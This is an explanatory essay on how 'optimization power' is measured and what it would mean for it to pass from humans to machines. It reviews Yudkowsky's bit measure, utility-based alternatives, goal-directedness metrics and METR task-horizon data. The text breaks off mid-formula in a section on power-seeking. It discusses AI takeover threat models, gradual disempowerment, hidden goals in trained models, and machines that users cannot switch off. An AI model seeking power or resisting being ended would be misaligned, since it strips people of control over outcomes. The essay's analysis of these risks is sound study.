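# The Transfer of Optimization Power from Humans to Machines

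## Background: steering outcomes, and the worry that machines will do it

Optimization power is the ability to steer the world into outcomes that rank high in some ordering of preferences and would rarely occur by chance. Some writers on AI risk argue that this ability is passing from people to machines, and that people could therefore lose their influence over the future. No founding text established the phrase "transfer of optimization power". Most of these writers instead describe machines taking control or people handing over power, and these descriptions do not always mean the same thing.

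A driver has to cross a city by nine o'clock. On Monday she picks the route herself. She takes the ring road because the bridge jams after half past eight and she dislikes paying for the toll tunnel. On Tuesday she types the address into a navigation program and follows its directions. The program now searches the possible routes and chooses among them, as she did on Monday. She still decides whether to make the trip and where to go, and she can ignore a direction or switch the program off.

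It is harder to say who sets the standard for a good route. On Monday she ranks the routes by her own mix of time, money and irritation. On Tuesday the program ranks them, probably by travel time, and it may well send her through the tunnel unless she has told it not to. She may also arrive earlier than on Monday, because the program uses traffic data that she cannot see. Her destination is the same and the program now picks the route, but the standard for a good route has also changed slightly without anyone deciding that it should.

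### The basic terms

An *outcome* is a way the world, or the relevant part of it, can turn out. For a driver, one outcome is arriving at 8:50 by the ring road without paying a toll. A *preference ordering* ranks outcomes from worst to best, and it can belong to a person, a group or a machine. This driver prefers a free trip that ends at 8:50 to a toll trip that ends at 8:40. Someone whose employer pays the tolls might prefer the earlier arrival.

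An *optimizer* is any process that makes outcomes ranked high on some preference ordering more likely than they would otherwise be. It need not have a mind. A thermostat is a weak optimizer, because it makes a room more likely to be at 20 degrees than the weather alone would. Optimization power is how much higher the outcome ranks than it would without the optimizer, and it can in principle be measured in bits. In a village with a single road, even the best navigation program adds no optimization power, because drivers would take the same route without it.

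An *AI agent* is a program that takes a goal and works toward it through a series of actions without a person choosing each one. Most agents today run on a large language model. If someone asks for the cheapest train to Leeds on Friday, an agent opens the booking site, compares the fares and buys the ticket, whereas a plain chatbot explains how to look for one.

*Alignment* is the degree to which a machine or an institution pursues what the people concerned want. Suppose the maker of a navigation program takes money from shops to route drivers past them. No matter how good the program is at finding routes, it is less aligned with its drivers than one that chooses routes solely for their benefit. Improving its route-finding only makes it better at bringing customers to the shops.

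An *existential risk* is a risk of human extinction, or of some loss from which humanity could never recover. A flood that destroys a city is not an existential catastrophe, because the survivors remember how the city worked and people elsewhere can help them rebuild.

### The worry before the vocabulary

In a 1951 lecture, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, the British mathematician and computing pioneer Alan Turing argued that if machines could think, they would probably soon surpass human powers, and that at some stage people would have to expect them to take control. He cited *Erewhon*, Samuel Butler's satirical novel of 1872, in which people had destroyed their machines for fear of being supplanted by them. Turing gave the prospect of machine control only one sentence, at the end of the lecture, and did not explain how machines would take control or what they would do with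 it.

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and feedback in animals and machines), considered machines that learn. One example was a checkers program that had come to beat the man who wrote it. Such a machine may act so fast that its owners understand what it is doing only when it is too late to interfere. Wiener warned that people should therefore be quite sure that the purpose they put into the machine is the one they really desire. The problem can arise even if the machine has no goals of its own, because the instruction it follows may not match what people wanted.

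Turing's remark is about who steers, while Wiener's is about where the steering leads and whether people can interrupt it. Neither had a general term for bringing about results that would otherwise be unlikely, which a chess program, an engineer and a government all do.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI risk, supplied one in two blog posts. *Optimization* (Yudkowsky, 2008) begins with the example of a Toyota Corolla. The car contains roughly 10²⁹ atoms, and almost no other arrangement of them would be a vehicle. Most of the other arrangements that would run would serve a driver less well. Rearranging the parts of the air conditioner, for example, would nearly always leave the car without air conditioning. The Corolla's designers therefore had to find one of a tiny fraction of the possible arrangements. Yudkowsky's argument does not require the Corolla to be the best possible car,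 and it isn't. Planning is a similar problem, since few of a chess player's many legal moves lead to a win.

Yudkowsky argued that it is useful to think of a process as optimizing when knowing its goal predicts the result better than knowing its machinery does. His example was again chess. A person playing against Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion in 1997, cannot foresee its moves but can predict with some confidence that it will win. In the second post, *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), he gave the contrasting example of a coin that always lands heads. Saying that the coin has a goal would add nothing, because "the coin always comes up heads" already covers everything it will do.

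Yudkowsky was thinking about AI from the start. He argued that a discussion of machines that could harm or benefit humanity on a global scale needs only the notion of a powerful optimization process. A program whose actions kill everyone is just as deadly if it is "not really intelligent", and a program with only a weak ability to steer can do little harm or good. He added that powerful optimizers need not share a preference ordering, so some possible minds would steer the future somewhere bad. Separating how strongly something steers from what it steers toward distinguishes Turing's concern from Wiener's while describing both in the same terms. But Yudkowsky conceded that nobody will be able to calculate an exact figure for the vast majority of real problems, and he offered the notion as an ideal for cruder measures to approximate.

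Commenting on *Optimization*, a reader called Will questioned crediting optimization power to a person, since what a person can build depends on the resources available. With a workshop, a junkyard and the internet, he might build a motor vehicle, but alone on a desert island he might manage only a litter. Yudkowsky replied that this was one reason he wrote of optimization *processes*, since a nuclear power plant takes an economy and a history of science as well as its engineers. If that is right, much of what people call human steering already comes from tools, firms and accumulated knowledge, and machines could take over a large share of it without any one machine outwitting any one person.

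### How long a task an agent can carry out

The navigation program makes one kind of choice for one trip, but current AI agents take on whole pieces of work. The usual measure of how large a piece they can handle comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, which is the time humans typically take over tasks that a given model completes half the time. METR times people on a set of tasks, most of them in software, and has the models attempt the same tasks. It then fits a curve of each model's success rate against the human time and finds where the curve crosses 50%. The horizon measures task difficulty, so an agent with a five-hour horizon may take only twenty minutes to finish a task that takes people five hours.

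METR's newest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), dates from 20 November 2026, and its full title adds "and are getting harder to measure". Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays the headline figure from The Information, a technology news outlet. He reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about one working week, and that this length doubles about every 3.6 months. He leaves out the success rate, which is 50% in METR's original measure. Somebody still needs to check the work of an agent that fails half the time, so people hand over less of the steering than "a week" suggests.

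The figure is also very uncertain. METR's earlier task suite had only about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours, and METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) estimated that the resulting uncertainty is often a factor of two in either direction. The new suite adds much longer tasks, but Faisal reports that most of its human completion times are estimates.

Independent checks of METR's data suggest that the trend is more reliable than any single value on it. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with the uncertainty in human completion times included, and doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error in those completion times as large as the ordinary spread between people would shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The statistician William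 Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recomputed the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that two-minute and thirty-minute tasks are nearly equally hard for the models. A rise from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore a much smaller achievement than a rise from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both multiply the horizon by ten.

A more serious limit is that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding its successes, is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to show, as in choosing a research direction. It suits coding and mathematics because a computer can check the answers. METR's update included a few tasks of the harder kind, and the models did poorly on them. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations,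 and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Still, Faisal reports that Anthropic's Opus 5.5 was "borderline above the bar" on the design task, whereas a year earlier METR had placed every model clearly below it.

Results from everyday work inside AI companies are even lower. In November 2026 OpenAI's *Research acceleration* update estimated that agents working alone succeeded at 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and at 35% of tasks that would take four to eight hours. By those figures, the tasks on which agents succeed half the time would take a person a few hours at most, about a tenth of METR's figure of a week.

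The contrast is starker at 80% success. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam, an author and investor, calculates that tasks at that level take about nine minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure is adjusted upward to account for ambiguous or impossible requests. Estimates extrapolated from METR's chart are 41 and 33 times longer, respectively. Part of the gap arises because METR's times reflect a generally skilled programmer, while a specialist who knows the code might need only a tenth as long. Naam attributes the remaining factor of three or four to the messiness of real work.

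"About a working week" is therefore best read as a figure for well-specified tasks with checkable answers. It describes what agents can do, not how much people let them do.

### The claim about risk

By late 2026, public statements of the worry had become much sharper. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, as seeing a "reasonable chance" that within six months a disaster will kill very large numbers of people or someone will overthrow the government. According to the article, this timeline is an outlier even among people who fear AI takeover, most of whom expect such dangers to be a few years away, and many premises of their arguments remain hotly contested.

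In the same month, AI commentators were arguing about "Handoverism". In *AI #196*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz connects the word to the question of how people who build very powerful AIs would avoid handing over power to them. Critics apply the label to Anthropic's plans, but Mowshowitz thinks the company has no plan.

Neither Christiano's warning nor Mowshowitz's question mentions optimization, and either concern could be warranted without the other. Christiano fears a sudden disaster. A handover could also be slow, as in what some researchers call gradual disempowerment, in which machines replace people across the economy, culture and the state without anyone seizing control. The claim that people could lose the future to AI can be put in terms of steering: machines do more and more of it until people cannot take it back, and from then on the results stop serving people.

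## How optimization power is measured

Yudkowsky's measure needs a list of the possible outcomes, a preference ordering over them, and a baseline, meaning the probability that each outcome would have had without the optimizer. The calculation in *Measuring Optimization Power* starts from the outcome that actually came about. Collect every outcome that ranks at least as high and add up their baseline probabilities. The sum is the chance of doing this well without any steering. Then take minus its logarithm to base 2. For a result x,

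OP(x) = −log₂ P(an outcome at least as good as x),

where P is the baseline and the answer is in bits.

Suppose there are 1,024 equally likely outcomes and the optimizer reaches the fourth best. Four outcomes are at least that good, so the baseline chance is 4 in 1,024, or 1 in 256. Since 256 is 2⁸, the score is 8 bits. If the best four outcomes instead had a combined baseline probability of one quarter, the same result would score only 2 bits. The optimizer would have done nothing differently, but a result that good would have been more likely without it.

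Each further bit halves the target, so 20 bits corresponds to about one chance in a million. Yudkowsky uses a logarithm because the raw improbabilities soon become unmanageable. Someone shuffling the letters of a book at random, for example, would need far more than a trillion tries to get a play as good as Shakespeare's. Logarithms also let us add the scores of unrelated results. A one-in-four result (2 bits) and an unrelated one-in-eight result (3 bits) together have a one-in-32 chance (5 bits). When an action's results are uncertain, *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), a blog post reviewing several proposed measures, averages the bits over the possible results.

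Only the worst of the 1,024 outcomes gets 0 bits, so even a random draw earns about 1.4 bits on average. Yudkowsky interprets the score as how surprised a person would be by the result if they believed nothing was steering toward it, which makes a high score evidence of an optimizer. But a commenter pointed out that if any optimizer that might be present would deliver at least 100 bits, a 10-bit result is evidence against one, even though a random draw scores that high only once in 1,024 tries.

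### The world without the optimizer

Most of the difficulty is in choosing the baseline. Suppose the driver with the navigation program arrives at 8:40. Compared with a car that turns at random at every junction, which might arrive by then on one trip in a million, the trip scores about 20 bits. Compared with the driver choosing her own route, which might get her there by 8:40 one morning in four, it scores 2 bits. The first figure measures all the steering in the trip, including hers, while the second measures only what the program adds. Any estimate of how much steering has passed to the program therefore has to specify its baseline.

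Alex Altair tried to formalize the measure in *Mathematical Measures of Optimization Power* (2012), but he could not work out how to specify the possible worlds "in the absence of" the optimizer. Absence could mean that the machine is gone or that it is present but idle, and the second reading requires defining what counts as doing nothing. One can imagine how to specify this absence for an AI program in a sealed box, but it is much harder for evolution or a forest fire. The optimizer is also part of the world, so no outcome that contains it is strictly the same as one that doesn't.

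A commenter suggested setting the baseline by replacing the optimizer's output with noise. For an AI that can reach the world only through a network cable, this means treating every signal it could send as equally likely and seeing which futures follow. This usefully separates optimization from physical strength, since a paralyzed person doesn't lose points for being unable to raise an arm. Altair replied that forest fires and car factories have no clear list of outputs, and that random output is not neutral. A car with randomly moving controls lurches and hits things, while a car with no driver stays still, so a parked car would score as a fairly skilled driver against a baseline of random steering.

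Counting outcomes avoids the question but introduces another arbitrary choice, the choice of which outcomes count as possible. For example, a program built to print the smallest whole number it can will print 0. If the printer allows ten digits, that is one outcome in 10¹⁰ and scores 33 bits. If the printer allows twenty, the same 0 scores 66 bits, even though the program has done its job no better.

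People also measure optimization from a human baseline without noticing. Yudkowsky observed that a solution humans find without effort already seems probable to them, so they give little credit for finding it, even if a chimpanzee never would. He thought this was one reason many people in 2008 could say that AI had made no progress. They counted only progress beyond what any person finds obvious, and machines had not yet reached that point.

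In the discussion under *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, one reader worried that optimization power would vanish with knowledge, since someone who fully understands a machine is never surprised by it. The reply was that the measure should use the surprise of someone who assumes there is no optimizer, and learning how the machine works doesn't change that. This seems right, but it doesn't answer a deeper complaint about the baseline from the same discussion. Getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert, and a good baseline should reflect that. But anyone who can construct such a baseline has already worked out what makes some tasks harder than others, which is close to what the measure was for.

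Yudkowsky did not claim to have solved this, and in *Optimization* he limited exact measurement to small, formal domains.

### What the result cost

The number also does not account for effort. Tim Tyler, commenting on *Optimization*, noted that if nobody counts the trials, the time or the resources, the "best" method is usually exhaustive search, which tries every possibility in turn. Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, objected that the size of a target is a poor guide to how hard it is to hit. A tiny target in a huge space is trivial to find if the whole space slopes toward it, whereas a larger one can be practically impossible to find if there is no slope or the slopes are misleading. In Phil Goetz's example, the task is to find the point nearest to zero, and adding dimensions enlarges the space and increases the number of bits without making the problem harder.

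Yudkowsky separates optimization power from both intelligence and difficulty. He treats intelligence as efficient optimization and proposes measuring it by dividing optimization power by the resources used. By that standard evolution is stupid. It built butterflies, which human engineers cannot do, but it used the time and material of a whole planet's ecosystem. A man who loses his limbs becomes less powerful without becoming less intelligent. He argues that difficulty depends on the observer's point of view. Once Deep Blue's programmers had finished their work, they could win chess games by pressing a button, but the program still had to find its moves in every game.

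Legg was not persuaded. The post had proposed the number as a measure of a mind's power, but a very simple algorithm on modest hardware could get an enormous score without being a powerful mind in any reasonable sense.

Yudkowsky's version is the useful one, though, for judging who controls what happens. A foolish king with an army may get his way more often than a brilliant peasant, and the king's preferences shape the country. Time and resource limits also affect the score indirectly, since an exhaustive search that needs ten years achieves nothing if someone switches it off after one. The score therefore describes a whole system in its circumstances, including its hardware, power supply and deadline. Legg's objection still holds when the aim is to predict how the same program would perform in different circumstances, because the score is a poor guide to that. The philosopher Nick Bostrom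 uses "optimization power" differently, to mean the design effort that goes into making a system more intelligent.

### How much better is better?

A ranking does not show how much better one outcome is than another. Suppose there are eight equally likely outcomes. Reaching the second best scores 2 bits. A gamble with equal chances of the best outcome (3 bits) and the fourth best (1 bit) also averages 2 bits. If the best outcome is a cure for cancer and the other seven are lunches of varying quality, almost anyone would prefer the gamble to the second-best outcome, but the two still score the same because the ranking has not changed. *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, which points to Stuart Armstrong for a related discussion, tries to fix this with utility functions.

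A utility function gives each outcome a number so that a person prefers whichever gamble has the higher average, or *expected utility*. The scale is arbitrary, like those of Celsius and Fahrenheit. Multiplying every utility by the same positive number, or adding the same constant to all of them, does not change the person's preferences. A measure of optimization power should therefore also stay the same when utilities are rescaled in these ways.

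Altair's 2012 definition fails this test because its result changes when a constant is added to every utility. He wanted constant optimization power to produce exponential growth, so he tentatively defined it as the rate at which expected utility rises divided by its current size. A rise from 10 to 12 is then 20%. Adding 90 to every utility makes the same improvement a rise from 100 to 102, which is 2%. Standard utility theory doesn't provide a natural zero. Altair argued that utility might have one, where an agent has no resources and so no means of acting, and he may be right.

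*Towards Measures of Optimisation* tried measuring utility upward from the worst outcome. With utility measured this way, the score depends on what share of the baseline's expected utility comes from outcomes at least as good as the result. The post rejects this score because adding a terrible outcome with zero probability changes it. The post also claims that such an addition can push the score as low as one likes, but the score approaches Yudkowsky's as the added outcome gets worse, because the differences among the real outcomes stop mattering. A simpler problem is that with three equally likely outcomes, the middle one always scores 0 bits, however good it is, because the worst contributes nothing to the total.

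In another approach, John Wentworth showed how to turn a utility function into a probability distribution so that maximizing expected utility is equivalent to minimizing the average length of a description of the outcome. Description length is measured in bits, but the number of bits that one action saves over another equals the difference in their expected utilities, so doubling every utility doubles the bits.

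### Why the conditions conflict

Later in 2023 the search led to an impossibility result. Six conditions look reasonable for a measure that takes a utility function and compares the baseline probabilities with those an action produces, but no such measure can meet all six. Yudkowsky's bits meet three, and a measure suggested by the mathematician Scott Garrabrant meets five.

| Condition | Meaning | Yudkowsky | Garrabrant |
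|---|---|---|---|
| Continuity | Small changes in probabilities or utilities change the score only slightly | No | Yes |
| Scaling | Multiplying all utilities by a positive number changes nothing | Yes | Yes |
| Translation | Adding a constant to all utilities changes nothing | Yes | Yes |
| Zero point | An action that leaves expected utility unchanged scores zero | No | Yes |
| Monotonicity | Higher expected utility means a higher score | No | Yes |
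| Linearity | A random choice between two actions scores the weighted average of their scores | Yes | No |

A seventh, informal condition is that the measure should be interesting and not weird. People should learn something from it that they don't already learn from utility functions, and it shouldn't be affected by things like catastrophes that cannot happen.

The proof is short in outline. By linearity, an action's score is the average of scores attached to individual outcomes. Call these v. By monotonicity, v must rank all gambles exactly as the utilities u do. A theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern implies that v can then differ from u only by a positive factor and a constant, so v = a·u + b. The zero-point condition fixes b. What remains is

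score = a × (expected utility with the action − expected utility at baseline).

This is just the gain in expected utility in some choice of units, which requires no new theory. Dividing the gain by the gap between the best and worst outcomes satisfies the first six conditions, as long as people who are indifferent between all outcomes are excluded, but it compromises the seventh. Since the factor a may depend on the baseline and the preferences, some clever choice of it could still be interesting, so the result is strong evidence against this line of search but not a complete refutation.

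The proof does not apply to Yudkowsky's bits because they violate monotonicity. For example, suppose three equally likely outcomes have utilities 0, 3 and 4. An action that guarantees the middle outcome has an expected utility of 3 and scores 0.58 bits. An action that gives the worst or best outcome with equal probability has an expected utility of 2 but averages 0.79 bits.

Garrabrant gives up linearity. He starts with a measure of disturbance, which is how far an action shifts the probabilities from the baseline, regardless of anyone's goals. One such measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard gauge of how different two probability distributions are. The optimization power of an action is the *least* disturbance that would have achieved an expected utility at least as high. If an action causes a large disturbance for a result that a smaller one could have achieved, only the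 smaller one counts. An action that makes things worse has a negative score, whose magnitude is the least disturbance needed to get back to where things started.

Suppose a project has a 50% chance of success at baseline. On Garrabrant's measure, an action that raises this to 80% scores 0.32 bits. Tossing a coin to choose between that action and doing nothing gives a 65% chance of success. A linear measure would give this half the score, 0.16 bits, but Garrabrant's gives 0.07. The same increase in probability adds more to the score the further it is from the baseline, which seems sensible for a measure of steering. Oddly, though, making success certain scores infinity, whereas Yudkowsky's measure gives 1 bit.

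The conditions are also debatable. Someone who wants money might take a menial job or commit a robbery and get away with it. If the job pays more, monotonicity requires it to score higher, even though the robbery is much harder to pull off. Whether this is a flaw depends on whether optimization power is supposed to measure how desirable a result is or how difficult it was to bring about, which the original definition conflates.

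Some people would define optimization without utilities. A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* argued that optimization needs only an ordering, and that a utility function is necessary only for an agent that must choose between actions with uncertain results, which natural selection doesn't do. This may well be right as a definition, but *Order-theoretic optimization*, an undated wiki page that takes the same approach, acknowledges that an ordering shows only whether a system is moving up. Comparing how strongly two systems optimize typically requires a probability measure or a utility function.

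### When nobody knows the goal

All these measures assume that the preferences are known. An observer can ask a driver what she wants, but has to infer the preferences of evolution or a trained neural network from behavior, and some goal will always fit. If someone flips a coin thirty times and then claims that a mind wanted exactly the sequence that came up, that random sequence scores 30 bits.

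Yudkowsky's safeguard is that stating what a mind wants and how powerful it is should shorten the description of what happens next by more than the length of the statement. Naming a particular sequence of thirty coin flips as the goal fails this test, because it takes 30 bits and saves only 30. The economist Robin Hanson commented that without a narrow enough prior on possible preferences, any behavior might count as optimizing something, though he found that this causes surprisingly little trouble in practice. Yudkowsky replied that most things worth calling optimizers keep their preferences for longer than it takes to observe them repeatedly. The measure doesn't apply to processes that have no preference ordering to infer, such as evolution going in a circle when gene variant A displaces B, B displaces C and C displaces A.

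*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) introduced maximum entropy goal-directedness, a measure of how well a goal predicts a system's choices. The measure is based on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that people are justified in ascribing goals to a system when doing so helps predict its behavior.

The calculation starts with a candidate utility function. For each level of expected utility the system could attain, from the lowest to the highest, the method uses the pattern of choices that reaches that level and is otherwise as random as possible. (Entropy is a measure of randomness, hence the name.) This avoids assumptions about the system beyond its goal and its competence. The result is the accuracy of the pattern that best predicts the system's actual choices, minus the accuracy of a prediction that treats all options as equally likely. Accuracy here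 is the average logarithm of the probability that the prediction gave to the choice actually made.

In one example, a mouse has cheese either to its left or to its right. If it goes toward the cheese 80% of the time, the best-fitting pattern has an accuracy of −0.50 and random guessing has −0.69, so the mouse scores the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes toward the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options. These figures use natural logarithms. In bits, the two scores would be 0.28 and 1.

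The measure satisfies the scaling and translation conditions. It gives zero for purely random choices and for any goal the system cannot affect. It also gives 0.69 to a mouse that always runs *away* from the cheese, because the goal predicts that behavior equally well with its sign reversed. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could make such scores negative.

This quantity differs from optimization power, because a system can pursue a goal with perfect consistency and have little effect on the world. Suppose the cheese falls through a trapdoor nine times out of ten, just before the mouse arrives. A mouse that always heads for the cheese still scores the full 0.69, because the goal predicts its every move, but it gets the cheese only one time in ten. Conversely, a company may change a whole city's traffic even though no single goal predicts what it does.

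MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure in a simulated grid of 4 by 10 squares, where an agent must reach a goal while wind blows it toward a cliff. As they made the agent's moves more random, its score fell toward zero. In a second experiment, they used an optimal agent and enlarged the goal area from one square to four. The agent's score for the intended goal fell because more ways of behaving would have done well, which made success weaker evidence of deliberate pursuit. This matches Yudkowsky's measure, in which a bigger target is worth fewer bits. But the score stayed high when the algorithm searched for the goal that best fitted the agent's behavior, because the agent always went to the nearest goal squares, as it would have if those were its only goal.

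That result also shows how much the score depends on what the observer chooses to look at. Given a flexible enough set of candidate goals, every system that behaves without randomness is perfectly goal-directed toward its own actions. Calculating how goal-directed a language model is toward the text it writes would therefore reveal little. If the observer overlooks the variable that the system is optimizing, the score can be misleadingly low. The score can also change in new situations, and calculating it may be infeasible for large systems. MacDermott and colleagues ran small experiments, and they describe a score as the evidence that a set of variables provides, so a low score doesn't rule out a hidden goal.

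Newer work has moved further from measuring results toward measuring the agent. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) compares a model's performance with what it could have achieved by fully using its abilities. A score of 1 means full use, and 0 means performance no better than random. In one task, a model has to measure blocks and build towers from them. A model that measures badly won't build the best tower, but it can still score close to 1 if it does the best it can. A score above 1 would mean that the testers had underestimated the model's abilities. Unlike Yudkowsky's measure, this one separates trying from succeeding, so a weak model that tries hard would score high here but low on his.

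*Active Inference Agency Formalization, Metrics, and Convergence Assessments* (2026) proposes to measure how closely a system's behavior resembles that of an ideal agent, which sustains itself by balancing curiosity with empowerment (roughly, its capacity to influence its surroundings). The measure is meant to detect trained models that have developed their own goals. The paper argues that agency is likely to emerge spontaneously when modern models are trained, because the function describing the ideal agent is smooth and convex, and therefore easy to optimize. This doesn't follow, since a function can be easy to optimize even if ordinary training rewards nothing like it.

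## What it means for steering to pass from people to machines

Optimization power is not a fixed quantity, although the word "transfer" suggests one, like money moving between accounts. The driver with the navigation program steers less than she used to and may get more of what she wants. Her neighbor also steers less, but he may get less of what he wants if his program sends him past shops that pay its maker. Counting the routes that machines choose would not distinguish these two cases.

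Three questions about any such arrangement need separate answers:

- Who finds the plan and carries it out?
- Whose preferences does the plan serve?
- Who can change the goal or end the arrangement?

A transfer of steering changes who finds and carries out the plan, but the other two answers may not change. A transfer that people make on purpose and can take back is a delegation.

### An example with invented numbers

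Suppose there are 1,024 possible outcomes, all equally likely if nobody intervenes, and a woman ranks them from best to worst. Working alone, she can reach her 128th best. One outcome in eight is at least that good, so she scores 3 bits of optimization power. She then hands the job to a machine that always brings about the outcome ranked first in its own ranking.

If the machine shares her ranking, she gets her best outcome, which scores 10 bits. If its ranking is unrelated to hers, its top-ranked outcome could be anywhere in her list, and she averages about 1.4 bits, the same as by chance. If its ranking is the exact reverse of hers, she gets her worst outcome, which scores 0 bits. Now suppose the machine shared her ranking and she relied on it for years, but then its maker withdrew it. Her skill has lapsed, and alone she now reaches only her 256th best outcome, which scores 2 bits.

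| Arrangement | Result in her ranking | Bits by her ranking | Bits by the machine's ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| She works alone | 128th | 3 | (no machine) |
| The machine shares her ranking | 1st | 10 | 10 |
| The machine's ranking is unrelated | anywhere | about 1.4 on average | 10 |
| The machine's ranking is opposed | 1,024th | 0 | 10 |
| Its maker withdraws it after her skill has lapsed | 256th | 2 | (no machine) |

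The machine scores 10 bits by its own ranking whenever it acts, so its power alone doesn't show whether it helps or harms the person. If she shares its ranking, the machine gets its 10 bits and she gains 7. If her ranking is opposed, it gets the same 10 and she loses 3, so gains and losses don't balance in either case. Some situations guarantee a loser, such as a chess game or two farmers who want the same field, but this is because the players' rankings conflict, and it isn't a general property of optimization power.

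The example understates the risk of handing over the job, because bits measure only positions in a ranking, not how bad the outcomes are. Suppose she doesn't know whether the machine shares her ranking or has an unrelated one. Handing over the job raises her average score if the chance of a shared ranking is above about 18%. Even if the alternative is an opposed ranking, a 30% chance of a shared one matches the 3 bits she gets alone. But if her worst outcome is death, she would be foolish to accept a 70% chance of it.

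Withdrawing the machine leaves her one bit worse off than if she had never used it, because her own skill has lapsed. That lapse also distorts any estimate of the machine's value. At first the machine added 7 bits to what she could do alone. After her skill lapsed it added 8, although it had not improved. Suppose the machine had instead slowly deteriorated until it got her only 2.5 bits on average. That is less than the 3 bits she managed before she had it, but more than the 2 she would manage without it now. She would still have the right to stop using it, but she would have good reason not to.

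Her ranking could also change. A machine with an unrelated ranking might persuade her to adopt its own. Its top-ranked outcome would then score 10 bits by her new ranking, but would still average about 1.4 bits by her old one. Whose preferences the machine serves depends on which of her two rankings counts, and no formula for optimization power settles that.

### Four hard cases

An aircraft's autopilot looks like delegation. The crew choose a heading and an altitude, the autopilot moves the controls to hold them, and either pilot can disconnect it. The crew have full authority to take over, but their ability to do so depends on how much time they have and how much of their skill is left. If the autopilot cuts out in a storm, they may have only seconds to work out what the aircraft is doing, and they must then fly by hand, which they may seldom practice. For passengers, the autopilot changed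 who flies the plane but didn't reduce their control, since they never had any.

A chess engine can do the steering even when a person sends the moves. Suppose a man plays correspondence chess, under rules that allow computer help, and copies every move from an engine. He can reject any suggestion, but if the engine is far stronger than he is, nearly every rejection will make his position worse, so he has a reason never to reject one. The engine also ranks moves only by how much they help him win. If he is playing his young daughter and wants her to win a close game, a full-strength engine will suggest the wrong moves until he changes its settings.

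An index fund buys the shares on a published list, usually in proportion to each company's market value. Its investors let a rule choose their shares, but this transfers very little optimization power because the fund tries only to match the market. If half of all randomly chosen portfolios did at least as well in a given year, the fund's return would score 1 bit, slightly less than a random portfolio scores on average. An investor who also cares about low fees and spreading risk would rate it higher. So people can hand over a decision without creating a powerful optimizer. Any investor can sell, but ordinary investors cannot change the list, and the fund's managers usually cast the votes that come with the shares, so that part of the steering has passed to other people rather than to a machine.

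The hardest case is a faithful servant whom his master cannot dismiss. The servant finds and carries out every plan, and every plan serves the master's preferences. The master seems to lack only the power to end the arrangement. But if he came to want the servant gone, a servant who was faithful to that wish too would leave. So either the servant does not serve that one preference, or something other than his own will keeps him there, such as a contract for life or the master having forgotten how to do the servant's work.

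If the servant refuses to leave, the master's comfort depends on the servant choosing to stay faithful in everything else, and the master could do nothing if he stopped. If a contract keeps the servant there, the master can still give him new orders and has lost only the power to dismiss him. A machine that obeys every changed instruction, but that its users depend on too much to switch off, is like the servant under contract. Its users still control the goal but can't end the arrangement, so the question of who can "change or end" it sometimes needs two answers.

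### Wealth and authority

Rich and powerful people also get improbable results. Robin Hanson raised this objection in 2008 in the comments on *Measuring Optimization Power*, writing that it was not yet clear how Yudkowsky's notion differed from wealth and power. Yudkowsky answered in his next post, *Efficient Cross-Domain Optimization*, by again proposing to measure intelligence as optimization power divided by the resources used.

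Hanson thought that dividing optimization power by resources made little sense. He suggested using economists' production function, which gives a system's output on a task as a function of its inputs and features, and so shows how much an extra unit of any input would add. In *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* (2008) Yudkowsky conceded that his division was "handwaving". If one mind gets 40 bits from a trillion calculations and another gets 80 bits from two trillion, the ratios are equal, but the second mind is probably much better designed. He also objected that economists compare unlike inputs by their market prices, which people have to set, and a society with stupid hedge funds will set them badly. Yudkowsky was willing to accept a partial ranking, in which a mind that does better than another with the same resources counts as more intelligent.

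That exchange helps to separate *intelligence* from wealth. Optimization power is measured by results, in bits, whereas wealth is an input, so a miser with a billion dollars in the bank may steer almost nothing. Another commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* called wealth a way of outsourcing intelligence, since someone who buys a phone gets the work of its engineers without being able to design one. By that account, people with money have always had others find and carry out plans for them. Their money also lets them choose the goal and switch suppliers.

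Authority is another input. The essay *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* argues that real-world power comes more from the authority and trust to get many people to cooperate than from brilliant scheming. Its example is Donald Trump, who is powerful because hundreds of millions of people consider the American government legitimate, not because his brain by itself is the most effective optimizer on Earth.

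If that is right, a program could become better than any finance minister at planning a budget and still be unable to enact one. Conversely, a bank might require its staff to decide on loans using a crude formula that optimizes poorly but that they may not overrule. Skill at finding plans and authority to change the goal or stop the process can therefore pass to machines separately.

### Power as the range of goals within reach

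People also use "power" for what someone *could* achieve, whatever they want. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) turned this idea into a formula so that they could study whether machines would tend to seek power, but the definition is useful even to someone who has no view on that.

They work with Markov decision processes, a standard model in which an agent moves among a finite set of states and each action leads to the next state with fixed probabilities. A *reward function* R gives every state a number and so represents one possible goal. A discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Write V*(s) for the highest total reward that the agent can expect if it starts in state s and pursues R as well as possible. Then

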